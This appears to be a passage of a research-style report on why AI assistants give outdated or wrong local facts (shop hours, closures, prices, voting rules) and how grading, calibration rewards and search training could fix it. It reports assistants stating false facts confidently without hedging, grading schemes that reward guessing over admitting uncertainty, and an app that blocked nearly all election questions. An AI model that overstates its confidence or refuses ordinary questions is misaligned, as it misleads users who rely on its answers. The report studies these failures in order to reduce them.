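| Claim or evidence was too ambiguous | 5 | 0.4% |

The true error rate could be between 1.9% and about 40%, depending on how many of the unresolved claims were wrong. Among the 773 claims that the evidence settled, 3.1% were wrong. The rate may be higher for the rest, because a model is more likely to guess at a fact that is hard to find on the web. But claims without evidence may still be true. Empirank could confirm only five of the 26 claims about accreditations, mostly because it found no evidence either way.

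The 24 wrong claims affected 20 businesses, or 11.0% of the total, and Empirank bases its argument on the gap between this figure and the 1.9% of claims that were wrong. Most of the gap exists because the model made about seven claims per business. If the errors had fallen at random, about 12% of businesses would have had at least one. The 1.9% figure is more relevant to a user who needs a single fact, and the 11.0% figure to an owner who cares about every claim.

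Empirank classified no claim as outdated, but some may have been. If a shop changed its closing time last year, the old time would count as incorrect if Empirank found the new one. It would count as confirmed if Empirank and the model relied on the same old directory. AI agents did the quality control, and laboratory tests show that models readily rely on old documents. Empirank's four labels also don't record whether the model hedged.

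Another company, Insites, asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about 10,000 local businesses in the United States and compared the results with each business's Google profile. Insites' *The AI visibility benchmark* reports that ChatGPT had information about 93.6% of the businesses, but only 55.6% of its results fully matched the profile. For Perplexity, 48.1% of results fully matched. Insites runs an audit platform for businesses, so it too has an interest in finding problems.

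These results look much worse than Empirank's, which confirmed 99.5% of claims about a business's identity, partly because one wrong detail is enough to fail a full match. Empirank also checked only businesses that the model recommended, which are probably better documented than most. Some of the mismatches in these results may also come from profiles that owners forgot to update.

Questions that combine several local facts are harder. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 900 such questions about shops and services in nine Chinese cities. Answering one might involve comparing several businesses and fitting them into a schedule. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, got 35.6% right. If a question takes three steps and each is equally likely to fail, that score implies about 71% accuracy per step, so fairly reliable lookups can still lead to a poor plan.

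LocalSearchBench (He et al.) scores models against a frozen database built from 2025 merchant records, and the dates in its questions are fixed. One AI agent filled in missing details about the businesses, and another rewrote their names, locations and contact details for privacy. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure whether an assistant's facts about real businesses are current.

### Open businesses reported as closing

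In July 2026, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, stated that Anna Mae's, a restaurant and bakery in Millbank, Ontario, would close for good at the end of the month. CBC reported in *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’* (2026) that the system had confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. PPC Land (2026) reported that the Illinois bakery was closing. The information was up to date but concerned the wrong place, so a more recent source would not have prevented the mistake.

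Google told CBC that the vast majority of its AI Overviews meet its standards and blamed a lack of reliable online information, according to PinMeTo's *Google AI Overviews are inventing fake store closures*. That explanation has some merit. Few businesses announce that they are staying open, so a search for news of a closure will mostly find pages about closures. But those pages presumably gave the closing bakery's location as Illinois, and comparing that with Ontario would have revealed the mismatch.

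The owner, Amanda Herrfort, typed a correction into Google's AI search bar. The reply contained an apology and a promise to fix the error, but no case number for following up. Meanwhile, customers emailed, phoned and came in to ask whether the reports were true.

At least two other businesses had similar trouble in 2026. Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* reports that Google's AI Overview listed the Viridian Bookshop as permanently closed while it was open. In early November, customers of Esin Restaurant & Bar in Danville, California, began asking why it was closing, though it wasn't. The owners traced the rumor to Google's Gemini, according to Novinky.cz's *AI asistent tvrdil, že restaurace končí. Majitel si nápravu sjednal sám*. Novinky.cz is a Czech news site, so its account of a Californian restaurant is probably secondhand.

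These cases don't show that false closures are more common than false openings. An owner who is losing customers has a strong reason to contact a newspaper, while a user who finds a locked door will probably just go home. Reports of false closures are also incomplete, because the customers who contacted Anna Mae's had all doubted the answer enough to ask, and there is no record of those who went elsewhere.

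### Wrong prices and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers at Stefanina's, a family-run Italian restaurant in Wentzville, Missouri, demanded a nonexistent deal after Google's AI Overview described an offer of a large pizza for the price of a small one. VICE reports that some customers took their anger out on the staff, and that the restaurant warned people on social media not to rely on Google's AI for its specials. The offer was apparently invented, but an expired one would have caused the same dispute.

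Unlike the restaurant, which had no control over Google's summary, Air Canada ran the chatbot at issue in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already traveled. In fact, Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel. The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy.

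Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application. It argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. It also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and caused him a loss because he reasonably relied on it. The link mattered to whether his reliance was reasonable. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of Air Canada's website more than another, or check one part against the other. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

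The link therefore did not excuse the answer. This also makes practical sense, because an unhedged answer gives the user no reason to click, and people seldom opened links in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. A reply such as "I think you can apply afterwards, but check the bereavement page before you book" would have given Moffatt a reason to look. The tribunal didn't have to consider a hedged answer, so nobody knows whether one would have changed the ruling.

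The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the duty of care came from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer. An independent assistant that gave the same wrong answer about Air Canada would raise a different legal question.

### Voting rules

Voting rules are local and time-sensitive, and answers about them are fairly easy to check against official sources. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots on behalf of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies threats to democracy. In June 2026 they asked each chatbot 15 practical questions about each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, with web search available.

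Before scoring the answers, the researchers used official state and local sources to write a full reference answer to every question. A language model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts then labeled each reply. An "outdated" reply presented an earlier election's dates or a recently changed law as current. In English, 6% of replies were outdated, 6% were wrong in other ways, and 16% were correct but had an omission that could cause a voter to fail. The table shows how often each model's reply was both accurate and complete.

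| Model | English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 points |

About 64% of the overall drop in Spanish came from missing details. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, also found a language gap when it audited six chatbots on current news. The chatbots did worse in Hindi, and nine of the ten websites they cited most often were mainly in English. A user who asks about a local fact in another language may therefore get an answer based on sources written for a different audience.

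DeepSeek gave outdated information most often, in 20% of its English replies. Across the test, 36 of its replies described the current election cycle as 2025. Some of these errors may have occurred because the model wasn't given the current date. The researchers reached every model except Muse Spark through a developer API, which may not supply the system prompt that a consumer app uses. Without the date, a model can't identify its information as being from an earlier election.

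Other errors appeared in nearly every model. In Arizona, a voter whose signature doesn't match the one on file has five calendar days after Election Day to fix it. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. For the election on Tuesday, November 3, the deadline was Sunday, November 8, but a voter following the old rule would have expected to have until Tuesday, November 10. The current rule is also temporary, covering elections from 2024 to 2026.

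The spread between models gives some idea of the cause. In Arizona, no model scored above 70% and the best and worst were only 23 points apart, which suggests that all of them had trouble finding current pages. In North Carolina, scores ranged from 27% to 87%, so the right information was evidently available, but some models didn't find it or didn't use it.

The models also did better when a question named the relevant rule. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 replies mentioned the signature check. Across three broader questions about mail voting, nine of 36 replies mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. A voter who doesn't know about the rule is unlikely to ask the specific question.

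De la Fuente and colleagues report frequent "false certainty", meaning unqualified answers to questions whose answer was conditional or had recently changed. They give no rate, and one is hard to calculate from their labels because "ambiguous, hedging, or incomplete" is a single category. It may include both a reply that usefully warns of a changed deadline and one that omits the deadline. An accurate reply that sent a voter to the official source for specifics could still get full marks.

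For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries with common questions about registering to vote, voting and candidates. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's replies and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, neither product's replies contained any.

Even so, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its replies in the second round. It did so in 88.2% of replies to "Where is my closest polling location?" but in only 33.6% of replies to the other questions. States United attributes this to the assistant not having the voter's address, so it can only send them to the official lookup tool. Assistants can therefore defer to a live source when they obviously lack the answer, but they do so less often when they have an answer that may be out of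 date.

For example, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its replies about races for governor. In Arizona, where candidates were still filing, every written summary from either product was incomplete. Almost none of the replies about candidates linked to the state's own election site, and many relied on Wikipedia. A list can be out of date even if every name on it is correct, which is why States United could report incomplete lists but no factual errors.

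In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of the replies without sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the models had probably answered these questions without searching.

Both studies collected their replies by June 2026, so neither shows how the assistants answered in the final weeks before November's midterms. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the rules may have changed since their test, and that developers may adjust their products as an election approaches.

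### Outdated news and unmarked errors

News is a useful comparison because journalists can check it and because some of its facts, such as who holds an office, change on a known day. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge more than 3,000 replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% of the replies had at least one significant problem and 20% had major accuracy problems.

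The 20% combines invented details with outdated ones, so the share of outdated answers is unknown. But DW, the German international broadcaster, gives two examples of outdated answers. One reply named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO, although Mark Rutte had held the post for about eight months, since October 2024. Outdated search results might explain the one-month delay. After eight months there would have been plenty of current pages to find, so the assistant probably didn't search or didn't use what it found.

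In a study published in March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism measured how often assistants admit doubt. It gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

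ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and never declined to answer. Fifteen of its replies included a warning that the answer might be wrong, so at least 119 of the 134 errors (89%) had no warning. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered.

The Columbia Journalism Review found that the paid versions of two tools gave more right answers than the free versions but also had higher error rates, mainly because they gave definite answers where they should have declined. The paid version could be worse for a question about opening hours, because a user who gets a definite answer is less likely to phone the shop.

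An article's publisher and date don't change, so this test measures how assistants express doubt, not whether they notice outdated facts. The products have also changed a lot since the test. It still directly counts errors that assistants gave without expressing doubt, which most later audits don't do.

### Why the error rates can't be compared directly

The three tests from 2026 gave very different results, and the one by the company Forum AI produced the highest error rate for election questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in that test contained at least one factual error.

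| Test | Questions | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | Common voter questions in three states | 0% |
| Forum AI, published in May | Elections, as part of a wider test on news | Nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting rules in ten states, in English | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | The same questions, in Spanish | 18% |

The differences probably come more from the questions than from the dates, whose order doesn't explain them. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their states partly because the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which is when outdated answers are most likely. States United asked routine questions and counted incomplete answers separately. None of the tests randomly sampled the questions voters ask, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary voter gets a wrong answer.

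States United's zero should also be read cautiously, since the first round covered six states and the second only three. Around February 2, in the middle of the second round, Google also began replacing its written summaries with lists of links for many election questions. A typical reply shrank from about 225 words to nine. A list of links can't state a wrong deadline, so part of the improvement may come from Google giving less information. Google's replies also stopped recommending an official site, whereas 55.6% of its written summaries had mentioned one.

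Testing a model through a developer API can also produce very different results from testing the app. In an early example from Germany's 2024 state elections, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, found that 45% to 60% of Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate, while the Gemini app blocked nearly all election questions. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* reported a separate German test in which Gemini and Copilot declined to answer questions about the electoral process, so users of those apps got no dates from them, right or wrong.

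Most of these tests also used each question only once, although the same model can answer correctly one time and wrongly the next. Small differences between products therefore mean little. A better test would repeat its questions over time and include real user questions.

Assistants can change before research on them is published. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it, when US users asked about registration or polling places. De la Fuente and colleagues note that their June results may not fully reflect such partnerships. They also say that developers tend to arrange these partnerships for major national elections, so a voter in a local or off-year election may still depend on whatever page the assistant finds.

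## Training the behaviour

A model learns to predict text in pretraining and to reply to users in post-training. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess at a pharmacy's closing time has a 10% chance of being right, the model scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know".

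*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" is a major reason why models keep inventing answers. It proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, however unlikely a guess is to be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed graded this way. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores affect how models behave. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

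According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn to write that way.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would therefore rank the model lower with this check than without it. The check wouldn't catch many outdated closing times, though, because a model can give the same one twice.

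### Would better grading be enough?

The main reply to this argument is that models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona and colleagues put the usual AUROC for this task at 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In the earlier simulation, even a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would have to discard about 28% of its right answers. To keep the loss below 5%, a model would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, which they say no current method reaches on such questions.

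The check removed two-thirds of GPT-5's errors but also one in seven of its right answers, so there is a lot to gain from rewarding caution. But a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, and removing those would probably mean losing far more right answers.

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment also included prompts that stated the scoring rule. Under a rule that made guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence, all four models tested would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. This could be due to poor self-knowledge or to habits from earlier training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them experimentally.

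An article in Live Science predicts that users would abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions, but it offers no data on users. Its objection is also weaker for facts such as opening hours, which an assistant can look up instead of declining to answer. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that no reward can solve the problem because language models can't detect when they lack grounds for an answer. That claim is too strong, since a model's confidence gives some indication of whether it is right. Still, their remedy of checking answers against a trusted outside source suits facts that go out of date.

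### A reward that includes the cost of searching

Kalai and colleagues recommend penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If *p* is the chance that the model's memory is right, answering from memory earns on average

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is above zero only when *p* is above 0.75. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only when *p* is above *t*, so a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

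Now suppose the model can search at a cost of 0.1 points, and gives a right answer 90% of the time after searching. Its expected reward for searching is

0.9 − 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5

Answering from memory is better only if 4*p* − 3 is above 0.5, so *p* must be above 0.875. The table applies this threshold to the three ten-month-old memories from the earlier example.

| Fact | Chance memory is right | Reward from memory | Reward from searching | Best choice |
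|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical symbol for gold | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Memory |
| A shop's opening hours | 0.63 | −0.48 | 0.50 | Search |
| A shop's price for one product | 0.08 | −2.68 | 0.50 | Search |

A model with this reward would abstain only if searching were unreliable too. With these values, searching is better than abstaining if it leads to a right answer more than 77.5% of the time. A search probably wouldn't be that reliable for a price behind a customer login, so the model should refer the user to the shop.

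The scheme fails if the model's estimate of *p* ignores the age of its knowledge. In the earlier example, the model's estimate for the shop's hours is still 95% ten months after its cutoff. That implies an average score of 0.80 points for answering from memory, so the model doesn't search. Answering from memory actually loses 0.48 points on average, while a search would gain 0.50. If opening hours stay the same for two years on average, searching becomes the better choice two months after the cutoff, and after less than six months even abstaining is better than answering from memory.

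The model has to learn that a shop's hours are more likely to change than the chemical symbol for gold. A larger penalty for wrong answers can't teach it this. The model is equally confident in both answers, so any penalty that stops it from giving the hours from memory also stops it from giving the symbol.

### Learning from examples and from calibrated rewards

The simplest training method is fine-tuning on examples. A developer asks the model each question several times without a search tool and compares its replies with a reference answer. The developer then writes a target reply in which the model answers plainly if it was usually right, hedges if its results were mixed, and abstains or searches if it was usually wrong. Fine-tuning on these targets makes similar replies more likely.

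If the model's answer about a shop's hours still matches the reference, this procedure teaches it to state the hours plainly, and it will keep doing so after the hours change. A better set of examples would repeat the question with different dates in the system prompt. The target could be a plain answer when the date is one week after the training cutoff, and a search or a hedge that gives the date of the information when it is ten months after.

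Fine-tuning the model on a business's new opening hours is a poor substitute for training it to signal uncertainty, because the new hours will go out of date too. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced invented answers and later increased them.

Another method is to reward calibrated confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers at MIT had models give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, then used this reward:

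reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with no confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence loses 1.

If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model scores highest by stating *q* = *p*, which gives a score of *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

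*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why some other proper scoring rules would be risky here. The logarithmic score, for instance, has no limit on its penalty. If it replaced the Brier score, a model that was 50% sure of its best answer would lose about 0.19 points on average by giving that answer and reporting 50% confidence, but could get zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 points on average.

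The MIT researchers report that this reward substantially improved calibration, including on kinds of questions not in the training set, and kept accuracy high. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But the reward calibrates a model against the reference answers it trains on. If those answers were correct at the cutoff, the model learns to be 95% confident in the shop's hours, and the reward doesn't train it to lower that figure as the months pass.

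### Training the decision to search

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, trained models to judge separately whether their memory is good enough. Their method has two stages:

1. The model practices answering questions both from memory and with a search tool. Each right answer earns 1 point.
2. The model answers each training question several more times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise the label is "no". The model then practices predicting the label, writing out its reasoning first, and earns 1 point for each correct prediction.

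When a user asks a question, the trained model makes this prediction first and then either answers from memory or searches.

The researchers tested two small models with 3 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Their decision score, given here out of 100, is the harmonic mean of two shares: how often memory was right when the model chose not to search, and how often the model skipped the search when memory would have been right.

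| Training | Qwen2.5, right answers | Qwen2.5, decision score | Llama 3.2, right answers | Llama 3.2, decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool, reward for right answers only | 38.1% | 0.1 | 40.7% | 2.1 |
| Same, minus 0.05 points per search | 33.2% | 47.3 | 36.2% | 53.4 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 39.0% | 60.6 |
| AdaSearch with fine-tuning on examples in stage 2 | 37.0% | 51.1 | 36.6% | 55.6 |

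Models rewarded only for right answers searched almost every time. Models also penalized for searching searched too little, because a wrong answer from memory brought no extra penalty. AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than the models that nearly always searched, and its accuracy was about two percentage points lower. Fine-tuning on examples gave slightly more right answers on one model and fewer on the other, and search decisions were worse on both.

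AdaSearch's decisions still wouldn't be good enough for the pharmacy example. When it relied on memory, it was right only 45% of the time with Qwen2.5 and 53% with Llama 3.2. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, even 53% accuracy means an average loss of 0.88 points. Accuracy was low partly because the "yes" label required memory to be right only half the time, whereas the pharmacy example requires 87.5%. When Lin and colleagues raised the requirement, the model searched more and gave more right answers, although its decision score fell.

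Time-sensitive facts are a further problem because these experiments used fixed answers and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A "yes" label for a shop's hours would stay "yes" after the hours changed. Labels can also go out of date during training. In one competing method, the researchers set the labels before training began, and they suspect the results suffered because the model's accuracy changed as it learned.

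### Prompts that discourage needless searching

Xie and colleagues tried to improve search behavior without training. Besides the warning and worked examples already described, they tested a separate step in which the model judges whether a question has an answer before it replies. For each question, they also added to the search collection ten artificial documents indicating that the question was unanswerable.

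The table gives averages for six models. The token total per correct reply counts the tokens (pieces of text) the model writes, a quarter of those it reads, and 500 for each search.

| Method | Right answers | Abstained when it should | Cost per correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Warning | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Separate judgment | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
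| Added documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The best method depended on the model. With the warning, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B abstained correctly 69% of the time instead of 53% and lost no accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, the warning lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while the separate judgment raised abstention by 15 points and slightly improved accuracy. A developer should therefore test several prompts on the model they plan to use.

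Xie and colleagues consider these gains modest and think a full solution may require training. For opening hours, the separate judgment would also need different questions, such as "Which town is this in?" and "Could this have changed since my training cutoff?"

### Using a staleness signal to trigger a check

Yona and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty should control when it searches. This works when the model is unsure, but it would not trigger a search when the model is confident about an outdated closing time. The drift probe described earlier could trigger the search in that case.

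A developer would train the probe on facts with a dated history, then use other facts to measure how often answers with a given score are outdated. If 30% of the answers with a certain score are outdated, the chance that memory is still right is at most 0.70. That is below 0.875, so the assistant should search. Software outside the model can apply this rule even if the model does not use the signal.

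Using the probe to trigger searches is probably safer than rewarding the model for a low drift score. Rewarding a low score could change the model's hidden states so that the probe stops working, without making any answer more current. The probe would also need retraining after each update to the model, and nobody has shown that it works for opening hours or prices.

### When the reference answer expires

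Any method that compares replies with reference answers can penalise correct replies about time-sensitive facts, because the reference answers go out of date. Suppose a developer records in March that a pharmacy closes at 6, and in June the pharmacy starts closing at 5:30. In September, a model in training searches, finds the new time and answers "5:30". The grader marks this wrong, but would give full marks to a model that answered "6" from memory.

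Outdated reference answers can reverse what the model learns. Suppose they are six months old and the model's memory dates from the same time, when it was right about 95% of shops. As before, opening hours last two years on average, so about 78% of the references are still correct. A search finds the current hours 90% of the time. The next table uses the reward scheme above and ignores the few wrong searches that happen to match the old reference.

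| Reply | Average reward from the outdated grader | Average reward if the references were current |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| Search, then answer | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The outdated grader rewards searching the least and answering from memory the most, so training would teach the model to avoid the current sources it needs.

Using only questions whose answers never change avoids this, but it does little to train the model to prefer current sources. When Xie and colleagues replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%, so scores on their questions would barely differ between a current source and one seven years old.

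Refreshing the references helps, but how often they need checking depends on the kind of fact. To keep 95% of the references correct, a developer would have to check opening hours about every five weeks. For prices that last four months on average, the developer would have to check about every six days.

A more durable remedy is to date each question and pair it with a frozen copy of the web. The prompt might give the date as 14 September 2026 and ask when the pharmacy closes that day. The search tool then returns only pages saved by that date, and the grader uses the hours that applied on it, so the reference answer doesn't go out of date. Asking the same question with dates in March and September also teaches the model that the answer can change.

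The questions should be dated from shortly after the model's cutoff to a year or more after it, so that the model practices with both fresh and old knowledge. Questions dated before the cutoff are less useful because the model may already know what happened next. Each new model therefore needs newer copies of the web, and the developer has to wait until enough time has passed to run some of the practice.

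The grader can also reward the model for saying when a fact was observed. "In February, a directory listed a 6 p.m. closing" remains true after the hours change, and the grader can check it against the saved directory page. But giving a full point for any true dated statement would teach the model to recite old facts. Suppose a correct dated statement from memory earns 0.3 points, and one with a false time or date loses 3. A model that is 95% sure that both the time and the date are right would earn 0.135 points on average. That is better than abstaining but worse than the 0.5 it could earn by searching, so it would give the dated answer only when it can't search.

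The 0.3-point reward should shrink as the information ages, and faster for prices than for opening hours. Otherwise an answer giving a ten-month-old price would earn as much as one giving last week's. These values are illustrative, and a developer would need to test whether models trained on them help users more.

### Training compared with instructions

A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, so it is the right place for today's date, the user's location and lists of topics that always need a search. If a state changes its voting rules, the developer can add that topic to the list the same day. System prompts also work with models that the developer rents and can't retrain. They add a small amount of processing to every request.

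Training takes much more work at the start. AdaSearch used 8,192 questions, and the model had to answer each one many times. A developer would have to repeat this work for each new model. The trained behavior is also harder to correct. If a model learns to search for every shop question and this proves too slow, the developer may have to train it again.

Instructions are less reliable than they look. Swapping in another model's search rules barely changed how often GPT-5.3-chat searched. In a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a right answer counted as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1. Telling the models that abstaining would earn half the credit of a right answer raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But all four models tested were still badly overconfident when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026) also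 tries to encourage abstention without changing the model.

None of these experiments compares training with instructions on the same model using questions about time-sensitive facts, so it isn't clear how much more reliable training would be. AdaSearch does show that training can get a model that searches every time to search selectively, although it often makes the wrong choice.

The two approaches can also work together. Kalai and colleagues propose testing models with several penalties for errors, each stated in the prompt, to see whether the models become more cautious as the penalty rises. If a developer trained a model in the same way, the prompt could set a penalty of 1 for restaurant hours and 9 for voting deadlines, and the company running the assistant could adjust those numbers without retraining the model.

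## Measuring whether the signals are right

A developer who has trained an assistant to warn users about doubtful answers needs to check that it warns them about the right ones. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, doesn't measure this. Suppose the pharmacy on Mill Street now closes at 5:30 instead of 6. "In February it closed at 6, so call before you go" gives an outdated closing time, but the user can correct it with a phone call. "It closes at 6" gets the same accuracy score, but a user who relies on it may arrive after the pharmacy has closed. "It closes at 5:30, but AI can make mistakes" is scored as correct, although its warning is only a blanket disclaimer.

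An answer can also be right by luck. If a shop hasn't changed its hours, an assistant that never checks them will still be right. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models without search on laws that had changed after their training cutoffs. ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right about 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, such as "lawful" and "unlawful", so random guessing would have done about as well. The models rarely declined to answer, and usually applied the old law confidently.

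### What to count

A flag, for this purpose, is any wording that marks a particular answer as doubtful, such as a hedge, an old date or advice to check. Once a tester knows the true answers, four measures follow:

share of wrong answers flagged = flagged wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers

share of flags warranted = flagged wrong answers ÷ all flagged answers

confident error rate = unflagged wrong answers ÷ all answers

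unflagged accuracy = unflagged right answers ÷ all unflagged answers

Researchers call the first two recall and precision. A developer can score stated percentages with calibration error or the Brier score, but most flags express uncertainty in words rather than percentages.

A fifth measure covers needless searches, those for facts that can't have changed and that the model gets right from memory. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's score for textbook questions penalizes these. A search that confirms a pharmacy's old hours isn't needless, because the hours could have changed.

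Suppose a test has 100 questions about time-sensitive facts and 100 about stable ones. An assistant gets 40 of the time-sensitive ones wrong and everything else right. The table compares four ways of flagging the same 200 answers. In the last column, as in the earlier pharmacy example, users are assumed to spend 2 minutes checking each flagged answer and lose 30 minutes to each unflagged wrong answer.

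| Answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Flags warranted | Confident errors | Unflagged accuracy | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 40 | No flags | 40 (20%) | 80% of 200 | 1,200 |
| All 200 | 40 of 40 | 20% | 0 | No answers left | 400 |
| A selected 65 | 36 of 40 | 55% | 4 (2%) | 97% of 135 | 250 |
| All 100 time-sensitive ones | 40 of 40 | 40% | 0 | 100% of 100 | 200 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row. For everyday errands, the assistant that flags 65 answers is better than the one that flags all 200, because it saves users 135 checks and leads to only four wasted trips. Flagging all 200 is better if a confident error is worse for the user than losing 67.5 minutes, as it might be with an urgent prescription or a voting deadline.

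That reversal depends on users acting on every flag. If a confident error wastes 300 minutes, flagging everything loses 400 minutes and flagging only the selected 65 loses 1,330. But if users ignore more than about 8% of the flags when everything is flagged, the selective assistant is better again, provided users act on all of its flags.

The last row shows a simple rule that flags every time-sensitive answer. To follow it, the assistant has to recognize which kinds of fact change, but it doesn't have to know which answers have changed. The rule is better than flagging everything, no matter how much time an error wastes, and better than the selective assistant once a confident error wastes more than 17.5 minutes. A developer should include this rule as a baseline in any test, because a more elaborate method may not improve on it.

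A low share of warranted flags isn't necessarily a fault. Because spending 2 minutes on a check is better than losing 30 to an error, even an ideal assistant would flag many answers that turn out to be right. The share also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The selective assistant flags 90% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. If better search cut its errors from 40 to 10 and those rates stayed the same, the share of warranted flags would fall from 55% to 21%. A developer who tracked only that share would wrongly conclude that the flags had got worse.

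If an assistant expresses degrees of doubt, the tester can vary how much doubt triggers a flag and plot the accuracy of the unflagged answers against their share of the total. Accuracy should rise as that share shrinks. If the assistant flagged 65 of 200 answers at random, the other 135 would still be about 80% accurate.

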